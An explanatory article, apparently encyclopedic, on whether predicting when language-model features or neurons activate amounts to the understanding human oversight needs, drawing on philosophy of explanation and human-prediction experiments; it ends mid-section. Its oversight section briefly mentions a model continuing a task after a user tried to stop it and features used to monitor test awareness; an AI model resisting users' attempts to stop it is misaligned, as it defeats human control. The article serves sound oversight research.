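# Human simulatability of model components as a criterion for meaningful oversight

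## What does it mean for a person to simulate part of an AI system?

To simulate a machine-learning model, or part of one, is to work out from its input what it will do. Simulatability is the degree to which someone can do this correctly. The term comes from interpretability research, which tries to find out what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the same test to very small parts of language models, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write a short description of one part, give it to a reader, and check whether the reader can predict when that part will be active. If the reader can, the researchers consider the description good and think they have begun to understand the part.

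It is much less clear whether a reader who passes this test knows what a person in charge of an AI system needs to know. The answer depends largely on what the parts are and what "simulate" means, and researchers have used both terms in more than one way.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. An activation is the number that a part of the network takes on for a given input. The simplest part to look at is a neuron, which has a single activation at each token.

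If every neuron represented one concept, describing a network would be slow but straightforward. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the ideal case, a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Changing that activation pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate strongly for several concepts with no apparent connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every concept.

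Researchers have therefore looked for meaning in directions instead. A direction is a combination of neurons with fixed weights, some of which may be negative. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several other uses of the word, from single neurons to the nodes of a circuit diagram, and names the directions found by sparse autoencoders as the dominant current sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that "feature" sometimes means a component inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the positive sentiment of a sentence. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property its content. Here "feature" always means the vehicle.

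A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, it works in two steps:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

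Here *x* is the list of activations at one token and *b* is a baseline. The encoder first turns *x* into a much longer list *z* with one entry per feature, keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the others to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining features, each scaled by its entry in *z*, to get an approximate copy of *x*. Training adjusts the two matrices to make the copy as close as possible. Each column of the decoder matrix is a feature's direction, and the matching entry of *z* is that feature's activation. The GPT-4 dictionary had 16 million features. Common choices of *k* range from 32 to 150, according to Barez and colleagues, so nearly all features are inactive at any one token.

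Gao and colleagues mention a feature that will serve as an example throughout. It is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". In "Please don't stop the music", its activation would be zero at "Please" and "don't", high at "stop", and zero afterwards. In "The bus stop is closed", it would be zero at every word.

An autoencoder learns features without being told which concepts to look for, so the features have no names. Each one needs a feature description, a short text about when the feature is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. They then showed a language model 40 of the active passages, with the relevant tokens marked, and asked it for a description that fitted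 them all. For the example feature, a good description might be "the word 'stop' after a negated verb such as 'don't' or 'can't'."

A description of a feature can be too broad or too narrow, as the research group EleutherAI showed in 2024 with a nearly identical feature. "The word 'stop'" is too broad. A reader who relies on it will catch every case in which the feature is active, but will also wrongly expect it to be active in "bus stop". "The word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A reader who relies on it will not predict activity where there is none, but will miss "can't stop".

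### From stepping through a model to predicting it

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticizes researchers for calling their models interpretable without saying what they mean, and proposes some meanings. The strictest is simulatability, which applies to the model as a whole. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training) and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective but thought the limits of human cognition allowed it to vary only a little. Under this definition, a model's size matters more than its type. A small neural network may be simulatable when a deep decision tree or a linear model with a great many inputs is not, and a language model with billions of parameters is far too large.

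Lipton used a separate term, decomposability, for the case in which each part of a model has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might have the plain label "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This is the closest precursor of the feature description. Lipton also warned that the meaning of a part can depend on the rest of the model. In a linear model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination seems easy to interpret, but it may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

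*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) moved the test from the model's arithmetic to its behaviour. It proposed experiments to measure the quality of an explanation, two of which are still used. In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output for a new input, usually with the help of an explanation. The prediction must match the model even when the model is wrong, so if it labels a glowing film review as negative, the correct prediction is "negative". In counterfactual simulation, a person who already knows the model's output for one input says what would have to change in that input for the model to give some other, desired output.

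Asking people to invent edits to an input is hard to do at scale, so Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the edits themselves and asked people what the model would now do. Counterfactual simulation has since come to mean predicting how a model's output changes when a known input is altered. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it formally. A model gives the answer *y* to an input *x*. The predictor sees *x*, *y* and an altered input, in which a new question replaces the old one, and guesses the model's answer to the new question. The predictor does this once without an explanation of *y* and once with one, and any gain in accuracy is credited to the explanation.

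The two traditions require different abilities. In Lipton's sense, a person carries out the same computation as the model, more slowly. In forward simulation, the person has to predict the output correctly but may use any method, including a rule of thumb. Someone who has watched a lending model reject every applicant under 21 can predict that it will reject the next one without having seen any of its parameters. This behavioural sense has largely prevailed, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) still defines simulatability as how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations.

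### What, who and from what

When researchers extended the test from whole models to neurons and features, they changed most of what "simulate" referred to. Any claim that something is simulatable leaves at least three questions open: who the predictor is, what the predictor must predict, and what information is available for the prediction.

In the work of Lipton and of Doshi-Velez and Kim, a person simulates a model by predicting its final output. To simulate a single component, such as a neuron or a feature, the person predicts its activation. Forward and counterfactual tasks both apply to components. A forward task for the example feature would be to predict whether it is active at "stop" in "I can't stop laughing". A counterfactual task would be to predict whether it remains active when "can't" is changed to "must". Neither answer includes what the model will write next. Barez and colleagues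 define a feature more strictly than most researchers who label features, requiring its activation to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Predicting activations bears on the first requirement but does not test the second.

Since OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the predictor has often been a language model instead of a person. In that project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2, then predicted activations from the descriptions so that the researchers could score them. Models replaced people because of the number of components involved. A person who spent one minute on each of the 16 million features in the GPT-4 dictionary would need about 130 working years. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already distinguished experiments on people from proxy tests that involve none, and thought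 the proxies most appropriate once experiments on people had validated them. A language model that reads descriptions in a person's place is such a proxy. If it predicts well, the description contains usable information, but a human reader may not be able to use it.

The information the predictor has also matters. It could be a description, examples of past behaviour, or the weights themselves. People can learn a lot from examples alone, which is why Hase and Bansal tested people after showing them 16 cases with the model's predictions, then added explanations to the same cases and tested them again. Someone who has read twenty passages with the right "stop" highlighted may predict the example feature very well without a description. A computer with the weights of the model and the autoencoder can calculate every activation exactly, but that wouldn't show that a person had understood anything.

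| Source | What is there to predict | Who predicts | From what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | The whole model's output | A person | The input and all the parameters |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | The whole model's output | A person | An explanation and the input |
| Hase and Bansal | The whole model's output | A person | Examples, then examples with explanations |
| OpenAI | A neuron's activation at each token | GPT-4 | A description |
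| Paulo and colleagues | Whether a feature is active in a passage | A language model | A description |

In both rows about components, a language model does the predicting. Results from the upper rows, where people predicted outputs, do not automatically apply to the lower rows, or vice versa.

### The criterion in three strengths

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines oversight as requiring one or more people to monitor an AI system's operation and output and to intervene when necessary to reduce risks. An overseer needs the power to act and what *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls epistemic access, which includes knowing that a risk is imminent and which action could avert it.

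Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers at the company already use features in this kind of work. They take transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly, look for the important features active in them, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being tested, and use those features as probes to monitor other transcripts. An investigator who works this way has to trust that a feature's label describes the feature well enough. If the feature meets the criterion of component simulatability, people can use the label to predict when the feature is active, which gives the investigator a reason for that trust. How good a reason it is depends on how strong a version of the criterion one adopts.

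The strongest version of the criterion is that component simulatability is sufficient, meaning that an overseer who can predict when a component is active understands it as well as oversight requires. None of the works above argues for this outright, but people assume it in practice whenever they accept a label that predicts well and don't investigate the feature further. On this view, an overseer who can reliably predict when the "don't stop" feature is active doesn't need to know whether the model uses it to complete song lyrics or to continue a task that a user has tried to stop. A single feature that people predict well but misjudge in a way that matters for safety would refute this view.

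Another view is that component simulatability is necessary but perhaps not sufficient for oversight, because an overseer who cannot predict a component does not understand it well enough. Lipton's wording suggests a similar view of whole models, since a person must be able to step through a model's calculations for it to be "fully understood". A counterexample would be an overseer who does the job well even though no one can predict the components' activity, perhaps by relying on what happens when those components are switched off.

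The most modest version of the claim treats successful prediction as evidence of understanding. Hase and Bansal apply this view to whole models when they write that simulatability "indicates" that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. One counterexample cannot refute this claim, because good evidence can sometimes mislead. The remaining questions are how often successful prediction misleads and whether it does so in the cases an overseer most needs to get right.

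## Is being able to predict something the same as understanding it?

Philosophers of science have argued over this question since the 1940s, mostly with examples from physics and biology. For about a decade, the leading view was that explaining an event and predicting it are the same reasoning done at different times. Few philosophers hold that view now, but several have tied understanding to prediction in other ways, and they disagree about which predictions count.

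### One logical form

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) starts with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops a little and then rises fast. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Once the mercury heats up, it expands more than the glass did, and the column rises.

This explanation contains two kinds of statement. Some describe the conditions at the time, such as that the tube is glass and stands in hot water. The others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they entail what happened:

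$$C_1,\dots,C_k,\; L_1,\dots,L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

The *C*s are the conditions, the *L*s are the laws, and *E* is the sentence that describes the event. For the explanation to be sound, *E* must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one law, and the premises must be testable and true. These requirements are the same whether or not the event has happened yet. We explain the event if we supply the premises after we know it has happened, and we predict it if we derive *E* beforehand. Later philosophers called this the symmetry thesis.

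The thesis makes two claims. The first is that any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim use this claim to criticize everyday explanations. For example, the explanation that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed is incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. The second claim is that any sound prediction from laws would explain the event after it happened. Simulatability depends more on the second claim, because it would let us infer understanding from successful prediction.

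### Predictions that explain nothing

A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming. Douglas points out in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that this inference fits Hempel and Oppenheim's form, with a general statement linking falling readings to bad weather. But the falling reading does not explain the storm, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both.

A flagpole raises a different problem. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon and the shadow has length *s*, the height of the pole is

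$$h = s \tan\theta$$

If the sun is at 45 degrees and a pole's shadow is 10 metres long, we can infer that the pole is 10 metres tall. The inference is valid and its premises are true, including the law that light travels in straight lines, but it doesn't explain the pole's height, because the shadow doesn't cause the pole to be that tall. The same equation, rearranged, does explain the shadow's length. The logic works equally well in both directions, but the explanation normally runs only from pole to shadow. Inferring the pole's height counts as a prediction even though the pole already exists, because Douglas counts an inference as a prediction if the person making it does not yet know the answer.

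The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) retells a third example, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The rule that men who take these pills don't become pregnant is always right, but the pills are irrelevant, and greater accuracy can't fix that.

Other critics attacked the claim that every explanation is a potential prediction. Michael Scriven, quoted by Douglas, argued in 1959 that the calling of evolutionary biology lay "in the tasks of explanation, not in those of prediction". After a flood, a biologist can explain that one species on an island survived and another died out because the survivors could swim. Nobody could have predicted this the year before, because nobody knew that the flood was coming. Cleland, in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural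 science*, later found the same pattern in research on particular past events. Scientists often accept a hypothesis without any successful prediction, and the predictions they do make are usually too vague to do much to confirm or refute it.

Hempel and Oppenheim could answer as they did about the tyre. A complete explanation would mention the flood, and anyone who had known about it in time could have predicted who would survive. This saves the symmetry thesis, but it means that biologists and historians hardly ever explain anything completely. Most philosophers would not accept that, and according to Douglas, most had given up the thesis by the late 1960s.

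Douglas thinks they went too far. When Hempel republished the paper in 1965, he cut a paragraph in which he and Oppenheim had written that predictive force is what makes explanation important. Douglas wants to recover that idea without reviving the symmetry thesis. On this view, an explanation is a tool for producing new predictions, by deduction or otherwise, and an explanation that produces none is scientifically suspect. It is easy to invent a story that fits known facts, and requiring new predictions limits such invention because the predictions can turn out wrong.

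### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, has an account of what the barometer lacks. To explain something, one must be able to answer "what if things had been different" questions about it. It is not enough to show that the event was to be expected. One also has to show how it would have changed if the conditions had changed. Woodward's main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

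$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r}$$

Here *λ* is the charge per unit of length, *r* is the distance from the wire and *ε*₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. A physicist who knows the law behind the formula can also work out the field of a wire bent into a circle, and can see what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

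Woodward counts only changes that come about through an intervention. The barometer's reading therefore doesn't count as affecting the storm, even though there would probably have been no storm if the reading had not fallen. To test whether *X* affects *Y*, an intervention must be the sole source of the change in *X*. It must affect *Y* only through *X*, if at all, and it must not be correlated with other causes of *Y*. Turning the barometer's needle by hand meets all of these conditions, and the weather stays the same.

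The difference between observing and intervening is easy to miss because the same equation can serve for both. Woodward considers a formula for the height of a plant:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U$$

In the formula, *Y* is the plant's height, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the amounts of water and fertilizer, and *U* stands for everything unknown. Suppose someone fitted this formula to measurements from many gardens. Extra water may make plants grow, or people who water a lot may tend to have better soil, which makes their plants grow. In either case, the formula will predict the height of another plant from the same gardens quite well. In the first case, it will also correctly predict what happens when a gardener gives one plant more water and changes nothing else, and it explains the plant's height. In the second case, it does neither. We can't tell which case is true from a good fit to the measurements.

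Explanations that pass Woodward's test can still differ in depth. For Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, a generalization is deeper if it continues to hold under a wider range of changes to the system. Galileo's law of falling bodies, *h* = 4.9*t*² in metres and seconds, correctly gives one second for a fall of 4.9 metres. On Mars the same fall takes about 1.6 seconds, and Galileo's law offers no way to work that out. Newton's laws do, because they replace the fixed number with a term for the planet's mass *M* and radius *R*:

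$$h = \frac{GM}{2R^2}\,t^2$$

Hitchcock and Woodward write that in biology and the social sciences, simple generalizations drawn straight from the data are often more accurate than deeper theories within the range of cases the generalizations cover. A test on familiar cases can therefore favour the shallower account.

On Woodward's approach, a better explanation answers more questions about what would have happened. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy have argued that the most detailed description should then always be the best. A molecule-by-molecule account of a gas would be better than one in terms of temperature and pressure, and a full list of a neural network's parameters would be better than any summary. Woodward's later work suggests a reply. Sometimes a few coarse quantities carry nearly all the information that matters, so once we know the temperature and pressure,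 the molecular details add almost nothing. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether features are good coarse quantities in this sense.

### Understanding as an ability

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, uses Woodward's account of explanation to say what it is for a person to understand something. Understanding, on this view, is an ability, not a state of mind. People can show it by controlling a thing, which includes repairing it or building another one, by predicting what it will do, or by explaining it, which for Ylikoski means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A wider range of successful predictions is usually a sign of better understanding, but Ylikoski warns against equating the two, since prediction is only one criterion. Prediction matters most when nobody can interfere with the thing, as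 with past events. Science also requires people to put their knowledge into words, which someone who predicts by feel may be unable to do.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and is always of something in particular. Most people who use a computer know nothing about its internal workings, yet they understand something about it. The knowledge doesn't have to be in anyone's head either, because scientists rely heavily on diagrams, equations and written notes. In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski build this into their theory by combining the counterfactual account of explanation with an account of representation based on the inferences people draw. By that standard, a person who needs a written description to answer correctly may still understand.

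De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, come closer to simulatability. They ask what makes a theory intelligible to the people who use it. By their best-known criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations" (quoted from the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*). For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, without knowing by how much. Whether a theory meets this criterion depends on the scientists' skills and can change over time.

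This makes their criterion much closer to forward simulation than to Lipton's step-by-step test. But the prediction must also come from a theory, so a person who has only memorized a device's past behavior doesn't meet the criterion.

De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, describes understanding a phenomenon as the ability to use a theory to predict how the system will behave. He makes intelligibility the crucial condition, so the theory doesn't have to be true. This fits the way scientists use idealized models that they know to be false, but the condition is permissive. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a just-so story, invented after the fact, can be intelligible and consistent and can fit the evidence. De Regt also accepts that a flagpole's shadow does explain its height in some contexts. That is plausible if somebody chose the height to get a shadow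 of that length, but much less so for flagpoles in general. *Beyond explanation*, a rival account, defines understanding a phenomenon as grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it.

### The feeling of having understood

None of these accounts treats understanding as a feeling, though people often do. Ylikoski calls the feeling the sense of understanding and thinks it is useful because it rewards curiosity and signals when to stop looking for more information, a signal everyone needs. But it doesn't give people direct access to what they know. The feeling and the ability can each occur without the other. In some experiments, for example, people felt they understood how something worked, then lowered their ratings of their own knowledge after trying to explain it.

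Ylikoski suspects that scientists are as prone as anyone else to overestimating their own understanding. Journals have detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. People in an experiment can compare their answer with an expert's, but scientists working on unsolved problems have no such answer to check against. They also depend on colleagues in other specialities and have to judge those colleagues' understanding largely by reputation.

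A good argument for prediction tests is that a short, fluent description of a neuron or feature can easily make readers feel sure they understand it, even though they may still predict its behaviour badly. Testing readers on new cases measures an ability instead of that feeling, but this is difficult because there are several abilities to measure.

### Three grades of prediction

An electric kettle is simple enough to show the differences between predicting something and understanding it. In many kettles, steam from the boiling water passes through a small hole to a metal strip beside the switch. The strip consists of two metals that expand by different amounts when heated, so it bends and cuts the power. Suppose it does this at 85 °C.

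Ordinary prediction is about what happens on ordinary inputs. Anyone who has used a kettle for a week can predict that it will click off soon after the water boils, and that it will do so sooner when half full. They may be going by the rumble of the heating water. The rumble reliably comes before the click but doesn't cause it, so muffling the sound with a towel would not keep the power on.

Prediction under intervention means predicting what happens when someone changes a part. If someone tapes over the steam hole, the water will boil and the kettle will stay on. If someone directs steam from a second kettle through the hole while the water is still cold, the kettle will switch off.

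Prediction under new conditions means predicting what the device will do in circumstances where nobody has yet observed it. Water boils at about 95 °C in a town 1,600 metres above sea level, and at about 83 °C at 5,000 metres. The kettle will switch off as usual in the town, but at 5,000 metres it will keep boiling because the steam is too cool to bend the strip.

The table compares four people who hold different beliefs about when the kettle switches off, and shows whether each would predict correctly.

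| The person's belief | Ordinary use at sea level | Steam hole taped over | At 1,600 metres | At 5,000 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the water reaches 100 °C | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| When the water boils | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| When steam reaches the strip | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| When steam heats the strip to 85 °C | Right | Right | Right | Right |

In ordinary use, nobody could tell these people apart. The person who believes in a 100 °C cut-off predicts that the kettle will stay on at 5,000 metres because the water never gets that hot. It does stay on, but the prediction is right by accident. Hitchcock and Woodward compare a formula that is correct only at scattered points to a broken watch, which shows the right time twice a day. The person who believes that boiling triggers the switch predicts correctly in the mountain town without knowing about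 the strip, so success under new conditions doesn't guarantee success under intervention. One surprising correct prediction is weak evidence of understanding. Stronger evidence requires a range of such predictions about the same kettle. Finding that a rule also holds for the neighbours' kettles widens its scope, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Woodward's view, it doesn't deepen the explanation of this kettle.

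Hempel and Oppenheim would accept ordinary prediction if it followed from true laws. A rule with exceptions, such as the one about boiling, would not qualify, but their conditions do not require a person to know what the tape would do. Woodward would require prediction under intervention, and would consider the understanding deeper if it also extended to new conditions. So would Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, although Ylikoski treats understanding as a matter of degree and so could say that the week-old user understands a little about how the kettle behaves, if not how it works.

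For de Regt and Dieks, ordinary prediction could be enough if it came from an intelligible theory that fitted the facts. Even the false theory of a 100 °C cut-off might be enough for someone who never left the coast. Douglas would look for new predictions, and would see little scientific value in an account that was right only about familiar cases. Scriven would not require any kind of prediction, because a good explanation can come after an event that no one could have foreseen.

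Predicting where the "don't stop" feature is active in everyday text is ordinary prediction, and so is predicting whether it stays active after someone changes "can't" to "must", because the edit changes the input but not the network. By Woodward's standard, a reader who correctly predicts the effects of many such edits has begun to explain the feature's activation, because the reader knows which words it depends on. That reader understands more than someone who predicts a storm from a barometer. But to explain what the model does as a result of the activation, the reader would also have to predict what happens when researchers change the activation itself.

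## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Most experiments on simulatability have asked people to predict a whole model's output, and explanations have usually improved their predictions only a little. In one series of experiments, people who could see how a model worked were often worse at correcting its mistakes.

### An experiment with five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of small neural networks on two tasks, sorting film reviews into positive and negative and guessing from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The census data is tabular, meaning that each case is a row of labelled values such as age and occupation.

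In each test, a student received explanations from one of five methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, then lists the words or values that pushed the output up or down. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, such as "the review contains this word". The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output flips. The prototype method shows a known case that the network treats as similar. The composite method combines the other four.

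Participants in earlier experiments could often succeed without learning anything about the model, so Hase and Bansal used four controls:

- They never tested students on an input whose explanation the students had seen, because explanations can give the answer away. A LIME explanation, for instance, includes the output it predicts. In the counterfactual test, the explanations covered only the original inputs, not the edited ones.
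- They compared accuracy before and after adding explanations, to leave out what students had learned from the examples alone.
- They balanced the cases so that the network was wrong on half of them. Otherwise a student who knew nothing about the network could do well by judging the reviews correctly. With the balance, that strategy scores 50%.
- They made students answer every question. If people can skip cases, a method like Anchor looks better than it is, because its rules are reliable but cover few inputs.

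Without explanations, students predicted about 63% of outputs correctly for film reviews and 71% for census records. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations. The first two columns split the predictions by type of data, and the last two split the same predictions by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
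|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold are statistically distinguishable from zero. Among twenty comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if explanations did nothing, so neither result is reliable on its own. The other eighteen don't show that explanations are useless, because their margins of error are roughly ten points in each direction and the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points.

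One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can be correct and still not help. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the edited version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the output changed to negative. Anchor explained the original output with the single word "bittersweet". Once that word was removed, the explanation no longer applied and gave students no way to predict the new output. LIME gave all three changed words very small weights, so its explanation did not suggest that changing them would matter. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right. Hase and Bansal concluded that better explanations would have to distinguish what is enough to produce an output from what the output depends on.

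The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the output. These ratings did not predict whether a student would get the edited case right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve predictions.

There is good reason to test people instead of asking them whether they understand. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) judges explanations by whether they help people predict a model's behavior. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does the same and cites two advantages. Prediction tests measure whether an explanation is useful to the person who receives it, while many other measures only check how well the explanation matches the model. They also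 reduce confirmation bias and the risk that explanations leak the answers. The first paper's title implies that people must be able to predict a model to understand it, but not that everyone who can predict a model understands it.

### Simple models in full view

Instead of explaining a complicated model, developers can use one simple enough for people to see all of it. Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested whether people can work out such a model's output by hand in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). This is close to what Lipton meant by simulatability. They recruited 1,000 people online and gave them decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums that produce a yes or no) and very small neural networks. The trees looked like flow charts. The other models came as arithmetic worksheets, with a blank for the result of each multiplication and sum.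 All the data were artificial, so nobody could use background knowledge.

People gave 930 answers for each type of model and got 77% right for the trees (717), 64% for the logistic regressions (592) and 60% for the neural networks (556). Guessing would have got about half right. The networks had only three nodes in each hidden layer. People took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations increased. This number depends on the input as well as the model. In an example tree from the paper, one input requires 17 operations and another 32.

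Slack and colleagues also changed the input slightly and asked for the new output. People could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing the calculation. The researchers argue that both abilities have practical uses. A defence lawyer might want to check that a model calculated a client's risk score correctly, and to argue about how much the score would change if one fact about the client were different. But they treat success at these tasks as only a minimum requirement for calling a model interpretable. Someone may fill in the worksheet correctly and still have no idea what the model is for.

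### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, in which participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model multiplied each detail of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some participants saw this formula, and others saw only the price it produced. For some, the model used just the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight details. The two versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so the groups differed almost only in how the researchers presented the model.

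In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, everyone except a comparison group that had no model guessed the model's price, saw its real output, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. The short formula was easy to remember ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot), and people who saw it guessed the model's price best. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-detail version. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were.

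The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not. The result was the same with 750 new participants after the researchers divided the prices by ten to match typical American ones. It was weaker for a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the formula had no clear effect on how far people departed from the model's price, but those who saw it made larger errors in estimating the actual sale price.

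This matters for oversight because an overseer has to notice when a system is wrong. People who saw the short formula could work out what the model would add for a third bathroom, but many still accepted too much of the result. They could predict the model's mistaken output but did not recognize the mistake.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, in which the numbers in the formula distract people from the odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Participants gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's price still on the screen. Those who knew the formula had guessed high, while those who did not had guessed lower because they wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout. This lower guess may have pulled their final estimate towards a more sensible price.

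The third and fourth experiments help separate these causes. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, the researchers removed that anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's price. They also warned about half of the 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again, but with it there was no significant difference.

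Anchoring on a guess therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Overload fits the results, but they don't establish it, because a warning about the layout would help people notice it whatever had made them miss it before. The formula in the fourth experiment also used only two details, which are unlikely to overload anyone, and in the earlier experiments the number of details had no strong effect on whether people corrected mistakes. Perhaps a visible formula makes a price look justified. The reported tests also don't prove that the warning changed the formula's effect, because the researchers compared people with and without the formula separately in the warned and unwarned groups. A significant difference in only one group is not enough to show that the two groups differed in how the formula affected them. On the most unusual apartment, warned participants who saw the formula still did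 somewhat worse than those who didn't, though this could be chance.

The experiments do not show that overseers should avoid looking inside models, since doing so helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find this model's mistakes. They designed the misleading apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much it would add for extra bathrooms. For everyone else, they suggest flagging unusual inputs and having people make their own estimate first.

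Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a more general account of the difference between predicting a model and catching its errors. Let *f* be the function that gives the right answer for each input and *g* the function that gives the model's answer. The model's errors are then

$$z(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq g(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

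Most explanations come from *g* alone. Chen and colleagues use causal diagrams to argue that such an explanation can improve a person's understanding of *g*, but not of *f* or *z* unless the person already knows something about the task. To object to the price of the three-bathroom apartment, people had to know something about apartments that was not in the formula. Chen and colleagues also found in experiments that people agreed with a model more often when its explanation matched their intuitions. This is useful if the intuitions are right, but it can also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

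The apartment experiments are also weak evidence against the claim that an overseer must be able to predict a model. People who could not see the model's short formula were worse at predicting its output than those who could, but better at correcting its worst mistake, which was overpricing an apartment. The evidence is weak because they still priced that apartment too high compared with people who had no model.

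### Language models that explain themselves

Several studies from 2026 test whether a language model's explanation of its own answer helps anyone predict what it will answer next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. When they also saw an explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. That increase is small enough to be chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

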